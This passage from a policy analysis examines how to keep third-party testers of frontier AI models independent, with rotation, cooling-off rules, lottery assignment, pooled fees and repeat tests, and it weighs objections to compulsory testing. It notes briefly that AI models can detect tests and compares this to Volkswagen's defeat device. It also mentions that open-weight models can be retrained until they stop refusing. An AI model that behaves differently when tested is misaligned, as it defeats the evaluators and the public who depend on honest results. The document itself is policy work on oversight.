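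A company may also get around a rotation rule. Italy required companies to rotate auditors, so in 1999 the dairy company Parmalat had to replace Grant Thornton as its main auditor. But Grant Thornton kept auditing a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands, which later turned out to have invented a bank balance of almost €4 billion. To prevent this, an AI rule would have to cover subsidiaries and subcontractors.

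Rotation also doesn't stop a developer from choosing a lenient successor. The Gujarat auditors described earlier could audit a plant for only three years in a row, and their reports were still badly wrong.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between a tester and a company it reviews, so that a job offer is less likely to influence the review. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an accounting firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm in the previous year.

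California's AB 1405 makes people who come from a company wait before testing it. For AI, it matters more to make testers wait before joining a developer, because developers usually pay much better. Lawmakers would have to put this wait in a statute, since California voids most contracts that stop people from working for another employer. Some good people would refuse to become testers if the rule closed off their best-paid next job. A one-year wait that covered only the companies a tester had reviewed would be easier to accept than a ban on working for the whole industry.

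### Assignment and pooled fees

If someone other than the developer assigns the tester, the developer cannot choose a lenient one, and the tester's next contract does not depend on pleasing the developer. Caroline Siegel-Singh has proposed that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio. A pool would work much better if testers were also assigned, as the Gujarat researchers argued.

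The United States came close to trying assignment for bond ratings. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign agencies to rate complex bonds. The final Dodd-Frank Act ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea first. The SEC reported in 2012 but never set up the system, so there are no American results to judge it by. The best evidence for assignment is still the Gujarat trial, which combined it with other changes.

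Levies have a longer record, including in infrastructure. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces mandatory reliability rules for the power grid, including on cybersecurity. It charges fees that electricity customers ultimately pay, and its regional partners audit the power companies. A power company cannot choose a more lenient auditor or withhold the fee after a bad report. This shows that a levy can pay for independent checks on critical infrastructure, although NERC does not test AI models.

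An industry can still capture a body funded this way. Power companies help draft NERC's standards and vote on them, and federal regulators can reject a standard but cannot rewrite it themselves. Drug makers' fees cover much of the Food and Drug Administration's budget for drug reviews, and the agency negotiates review deadlines with the companies every five years. If developers could bargain over an AI testing fund in the same way, they might trade money for shorter tests. Congress could reduce that risk by setting the levy by formula and keeping developers off the fund's board.

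The FRONTIER Act already makes large developers pay a registration fee, but the fee can only cover the cost of running the register. Congress would have to expand the fee's permitted uses before it could pay for reviews.

### Repeat tests

Repeat tests make it more likely that someone catches a lenient review, whatever caused the leniency. Sarbanes-Oxley set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, funded mostly by fees on public companies, to inspect auditors' work. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and others at least every three years. In 2023 its inspectors found serious faults in about 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed. They mostly choose risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, but the figure suggests that the other Sarbanes-Oxley rules had not ensured careful work.

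The checks have to come as a surprise. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the oversight board and got confidential lists of which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Staff then improved the paperwork for those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A body that repeats AI tests would need to keep secret which tests it plans to repeat and have its own cooling-off rule.

A second test is also more useful if it differs from the first. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official laboratory tests because their software detected the test and cut emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars on real roads with portable equipment and found one producing up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. AI models can also detect tests, so a second IVO might get the same false result if it only reran the first one's simulation of a pumping station.

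The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary order a repeat assessment but does not require any. It doesn't specify who would choose or pay for the second IVO. If the under secretary told the developer to "obtain" another assessment, the developer could choose the IVO again. A better rule would require the under secretary to choose the second IVO and to order repeats of a fixed share of reviews each year. The main drawback is that each repeat takes up experts who could be reviewing something else.

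### Government testers and the Boeing warning

A developer neither chooses nor pays a government tester. But the tester needs a legal right to see unreleased models, which New York's state centre lacks. Without that right, the developer can still influence the tester by controlling access.

Government oversight can become a formality if the company employs the people who do the checks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees check designs on its behalf. In 2009 it let Boeing select and manage these employees, who went on to approve much of the 737 MAX. In 2018 and 2019, two of these planes crashed and killed 346 people after a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down.

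A House committee that investigated the crashes described a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA had about 45 people overseeing some 1,500 at Boeing. Boeing had also failed to tell FAA engineers important facts about MCAS, so delegation was not the only cause. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more say over who could do delegated work and made it illegal to interfere with those people.

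Evaluators embedded in AI companies resemble Boeing's reviewers, and they too have excellent access. Their position would be safer if an outside body chose them, paid them and decided whether to renew their contracts. It would also help if they could report to that body without going through a manager at the company.

Government testers answer to politicians, and CAISI's troubles in 2026 showed the risk. A separate board would not necessarily be safer. The SEC, for example, removed the chairman of the accounting oversight board in 2021. Fixed terms, a protected budget and a duty to publish findings would make interference harder to hide. Assigning private testers by public lottery would also help, because an official could not quietly send a lenient reviewer to a favoured company.

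### One developer and three testers

Suppose a developer has a model that can take over the controllers at a simulated pumping station in 1 attempt out of 100. Three licensed IVOs could review it. Alder would make 300 attempts, Birch 100 and Cedar 30. If the attempts are independent, Alder has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, Birch 63 per cent and Cedar 26 per cent.

If developers can choose their own tester, one that wants to find faults hires Alder, while one that wants a clean report hires Cedar. Alder and Birch notice that they are losing work, which gives them a reason to cut their own tests.

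Now suppose a public body assigns the IVO at random and pays it from a shared fund. The table shows the chance that the review finds the weakness.

| Arrangement | Chance of finding the weakness |
|---|---|
| Developer chooses Cedar | 26% |
| Developer chooses Alder | 95% |
| Lot among all three | 62% |
| Lot, with a second IVO repeating every review | 89% |
| Lot, with a minimum of 300 attempts | 95% |

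The lottery more than doubles the chance for the developer that wanted Cedar, but lowers it for the careful developer that would have hired Alder. The law should therefore let a developer commission extra reviews, as long as it still undergoes the assigned one.

Pooled fees also leave Cedar with a reason to do little testing, even though it no longer gains by pleasing the developer. If the pool pays every IVO $1 million per review, Cedar keeps more of the money by stopping after 30 attempts. The pool would have to require a minimum amount of testing or pay for the testing done, and someone would have to check how much Cedar did.

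The lottery may also pick an unqualified tester. Suppose Alder's staff are experts on biological weapons and have never handled a pump controller. They set up the simulation wrongly, so their 300 attempts find nothing. The average for a lottery among all three then falls to 30 per cent, barely better than letting the developer hire Cedar. A lottery between Birch and Cedar, which both know the equipment, would average 45 per cent. The public body would therefore have to keep a list of competent testers in each field and draw only from it. If only one IVO knows pump controllers, the developer and the IVO can both predict who will get the work. A repeat test by a government laboratory would matter most in that case.

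Funding the reviews is the easier part. If six developers each had two reviews a year at $1 million per review, and a second IVO repeated one review in five, the total cost would be $14.4 million a year, or $2.4 million per developer. A company just large enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have spent an average of about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the levy would be less than 0.1 per cent of that spending.

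If a lottery assigned the IVO, the developer could no longer threaten to hire a different one, but the IVO would still depend on the developer for access. IVO staff might also hope to work for the developer later, so a cooling-off rule would still be necessary.

### How many experts would a ban exclude?

A wide ban on ties to the AI industry would leave very few people to do the reviews. If it covered everyone who had worked for a developer, or might soon do so, it would exclude many of the people who understand the models best. The Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues gives some idea of how quickly people change jobs. It lists 18 lead writers, contributors and advisers. By the time it came out in November, one had gone to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to a California state agency. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the report.

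A narrower rule could bar people from reviewing a company that had employed or paid them in the past year or two, and require them to disclose older ties. They could still review other developers. Some bias could remain, since a former OpenAI engineer might be too harsh on Anthropic, or too lenient in the hope of a job there. Disclosure and a second reviewer with a different background would help.

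The rule could be stricter for the infrastructure part of a review, because most engineers who know pumps and substations have never worked for a frontier developer. They are more likely to have conflicts of interest involving the companies that make the equipment. An engineer who helped design a pump controller might not want to report how easily a model took it over. None of the American clauses specifically requires a tester to disclose that kind of tie, although the Massachusetts certificate covers any fact that could reasonably bear on a tester's independence from the developer. The under secretary could include equipment makers when writing the conflict rules for IVOs.

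## What are the arguments against compulsory testing?

The objections depend largely on the proposal. A review that can hold back a model for 60 days may keep a useful tool from the people who protect water and power systems, while a yearly audit causes no delay but may give those people too much confidence. Opponents also argue that compulsory testing amounts to licensing, adds to a confusing mix of state and federal rules, and misses many of the systems that plants use.

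### Delay for defenders

A model that can break into a utility's network can also help the utility find its weak points before attackers do. If the law delays the model's release, defenders have to wait for it while attackers keep using the tools they already have. OpenAI made this argument against the Massachusetts evaluations, which would not delay a release. The argument applies better to Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, under which the NSA could review a model for 30 days, or 60 with an extension.

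A utility that had to use an older model for another 60 days might miss flaws that a newer one would find. GPT-6 Astra came only about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol and did far better in the British network tests.

Gottheimer wants defenders to have these models too. His September bill, H.R. 10519, would create a pilot programme at CISA that gives infrastructure operators free use of frontier models, along with technical help. Nonprofit, publicly owned, rural and small operators would get priority. The bill would authorise $100 million for 2027 to 2031, Starks reports, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. A separate White House pilot in Texas relies on companies donating their services, and critics point out that it has no significant budget. Gottheimer's pilot is voluntary and tied to infrastructure, but it would not test the models.

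The $100 million is small for the job. Divided among the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems, it comes to $2,000 each, or $400 a year for five years. Each year's share would pay for about two runs of the British simulated attack at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168, leaving little for the staff who have to fix the problems the model finds.

Defenders could instead get a new model while the review is under way. President Trump's June order does not provide for this, because the government's 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk. A clause in the FRONTIER Act is more useful. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a developer can deploy a model confidentially for security reasons and postpone its public report, as long as the under secretary of commerce for AI security gets the report by the day of deployment.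 That bill requires no review before release, but Congress could copy the clause into a bill that requires one.

Early access would answer the objection fairly well for large defenders. A company that makes pump controllers could spend the 30 days finding and fixing flaws in its own software, and every plant that installed the update would benefit. A town with one IT employee could do much less in that time. Running an unreviewed agent in a working plant would also be unwise, given what OpenAI's agents did in July, so early users should work on test networks and copies of software. Some of the most urgent repairs do not need a new model, since the summer's attackers reached water systems through controllers that anyone could find online.

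The wait also depends on how many reviewers are available. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the Institute for Law & AI, ten times what Congress gave it for 2026. Private testers are scarce too. One opponent told Illinois legislators that their bill "requires companies to hire auditors who don't exist", according to NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues”* (2026). But the opinion piece in The Korea Times argues that testing professions usually form after the technology arrives, as when an insurance investigator opened Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because electricity was burning down buildings.

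### Licensing and competition with China

The Trump administration objects to making testing compulsory. The June order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in March the White House had published a legislative framework that opposed any new federal body to regulate AI and preferred existing regulators and industry standards. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Plan Strict New Laws for the Tech Sector* reports that Trump has repeatedly argued that mandatory rules would hold back American competitiveness.

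The White House has also opposed much milder rules. In February it told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on frontier developers whose main duties did not include licensing or outside testing. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) lists those duties as publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, with protection for whistleblowers.

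Whether compulsory testing amounts to licensing depends on what happens after a bad result. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill would impose full licensing, since nobody could deploy an advanced system without federal approval. Gottheimer's bill is close to licensing, because a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would not need anyone's approval to release a model.

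Critics of licensing worry that an official who can hold back a product can also favour one company over another. That worry is reasonable, but the government has already taken a model offline without any testing law. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes how the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight. The FRONTIER Act would limit emergency orders and let developers challenge them, so developers might well be safer from arbitrary decisions with that law than without it.

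Some developers seem to support compulsory testing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by AI companies, with a majority-independent board and government backing. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the American market. The testing would be fairly independent, though not specific to infrastructure. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the plan, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Their support makes it harder to argue that a required test would cripple American companies, although the largest companies can afford it most easily.

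Supporters of the competitive argument can point to a gap in the plan. Hassabis would apply the tests to every frontier model, whatever its country of origin, but TechCentral notes that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers take part. The government could keep an untested Chinese model out of American businesses that obey the law, but it could not easily stop people from downloading the weights or a customer in Brazil from buying the Chinese model while the American one was under review.

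One objection to compulsory testing is that it could mean falling behind in research. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) replies with a comparison to the drug industry, where companies keep developing new compounds while regulators decide which ones can go on sale. Similarly, an AI developer under a 30-day review would lose a month of sales but could go on training the next model. This is a good answer to the concern about research, but a utility that wanted the finished model would still have to wait for it.

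Supporters of outright licensing can also point to the size of the harm. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that insurance and compensation funds depend on someone being able to pay for the damage afterwards, and no one can pay for a catastrophe. This argument is much weaker for a chlorine overdose in one town, where victims can sue and insurers can pay.

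### Conflicting rules

Developers may have to satisfy several states and the federal government at once. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), has argued for a single national standard. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also argued for one in June because, they wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, AI's risks "don't stop at state lines".

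Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the tech trade group CCIA, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the total rests on CCIA's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025, so it is almost no help in estimating the cost of testing frontier models. By a rough calculation, if three states each required a separate $1 million audit, a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue would spend 0.6 per cent of that revenue on audits. Staff time and conflicting deadlines might be a bigger problem for the company than the fees.

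Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that there was no evidence that AI companies could not comply with existing laws. Illinois passed its audit rule after he wrote this, but OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the rule, which helps his case. His argument would be less convincing if ten states each wanted their own evaluators inside the same company.

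The FRONTIER Act's sponsors first proposed a broader measure. Their June draft would have blocked some state AI laws for three years, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also wrote to oppose it. The act as introduced would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers about catastrophic risk only in public disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still lists the override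 among its objections.

The July text would also apparently block state laws at once, because the clause that blocks them has no start date of its own, while most federal duties would come later. If a law with that wording took effect on March 1, 2027, New York could no longer enforce its incident reporting, and the federal reporting system might not open until late August. The Illinois audits planned for January 2028 would never start, and the first federal audits would not be due until that March. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill in *What They're Saying* from Lori Trahan's office, asked Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

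Trahan's November version would set a federal minimum and override only weaker state laws. This meets the objections of Carson and the state lawmakers, but it gives the industry less of the uniformity it wants. It also leaves open who decides which law is "more protective", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. Massachusetts would require an evaluation every 120 days and the federal bill every six months, but only the federal bill sets deadlines for the developer's response, so a court could reasonably call either one stronger. Congress could avoid much of this problem by letting one review count under every law whose requirements it meets, as Illinois already allows for equivalent federal rules.

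### False assurance

A test can do harm if people trust it too much. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Hatheway object only to weak testing, but several of the proposals would produce it.

Suppose a utility's own checks catch 60 per cent of the dangerous faults in the AI products it buys and miss 40 per cent. A new law then requires an outside test that removes 30 per cent of the faults before sale. If the utility checks as carefully as before, only 28 per cent of the original faults get through. But if the manager sees the certificate and cuts back until the utility's checks catch only 40 per cent, 42 per cent get through, slightly more than with no outside test. These figures are invented and assume that the two sets of checks miss faults independently, but they show that when an outside test removes only a modest share of faults, a limited cutback in other checks can cancel its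 benefit. A certificate that stated what the tester left out, including the plant itself, would give the manager less excuse to cut back.

A company might also use a good test report as a defence in court. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still decide that a careful company would have done more. Federal approval sometimes gives a company more protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that a patient could not sue under state law over the safety of a federally approved catheter, because Congress had barred states from adding their own requirements for such devices. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over the label of an approved drug, a type of product for which the law had no such bar.

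The FRONTIER Act protects IVOs from most lawsuits but gives developers and operators no defence. A developer might still argue, as Medtronic did, that a negligence verdict is a new state obligation, which the bill forbids. It would probably lose, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. Congress could settle the matter by stating in the bill that a favourable review does not excuse anyone from liability.

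### Systems that the rules miss

The FRONTIER Act deliberately leaves out most AI companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored it, praised its focus on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" in a statement from Jay Obernolte's office. That focus makes some sense for hacking, since the largest models have usually been the most capable, but size is a poor guide to danger inside a plant, where the model that regulates a pump may be tiny. If the utility installed that model in 2019, tests triggered by new releases will not cover it.

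A lower threshold would not help much. Sanders and Casar's bill sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American figure, according to The Standard. That would cover more general-purpose models but still miss almost everything that runs on a plant's controllers.

Models with downloadable weights create a different gap. A developer can publish a model that refuses to help with attacks, and someone else can retrain it until it stops refusing. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order against a model would also cover versions made by fine-tuning it or merging it with another. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not reach an unconnected person who has a copy. It would be better for testers to fine-tune the model themselves before release.

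### Duties on operators

Several of these objections support regulating how a plant uses AI, regardless of who built it. Ben Lorica, a writer on data and AI who is cautious about new regulation, would by default apply existing laws to AI in each industry. His main doubt about reviewing developers' internal models is who would set the criteria and decide that a model was safe enough (*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica, 2026). An engineer at a waterworks has a clearer standard, because the plant already has legal limits for chlorine.

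A law could forbid a utility to let an AI system change safety-related settings until someone had checked the system at that site. This would make testing compulsory for infrastructure and require it before deployment in the strict sense. The testing would be independent if the checker worked for neither the utility nor the supplier. The law would cover small, old and altered models, and it would not delay the release of any frontier model.

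States could probably require testing even if the FRONTIER Act passed as introduced, because the bill lets them regulate the companies and public bodies that use AI. The bill's definition of a developer could complicate this, because it covers anyone who trains or owns a model for internal use, which might include a utility that built its own pump-failure predictor. But the bill blocks only state rules about catastrophic risk, so a rule requiring an ordinary check on chlorine dosing should still be allowed.

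The cost of testing would fall on organizations with much less money than OpenAI. If a site check took an engineer two days at $1,000 a day, checking all 50,000 community water systems once would cost $100 million, as much as Gottheimer's whole pilot. Only plants that let AI control equipment would need a check, so the actual cost would start far lower, and a grant could cover it for small towns.

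Operators may resist as strongly as developers do. In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, with support from water industry associations. A federal appeals court suspended the policy in July, and the agency withdrew it in October. A requirement to test AI would need clear authority from Congress or a state legislature to avoid the same result.

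A duty on operators would not replace tests of frontier models, because operators cannot examine the models that attackers use against their plants.
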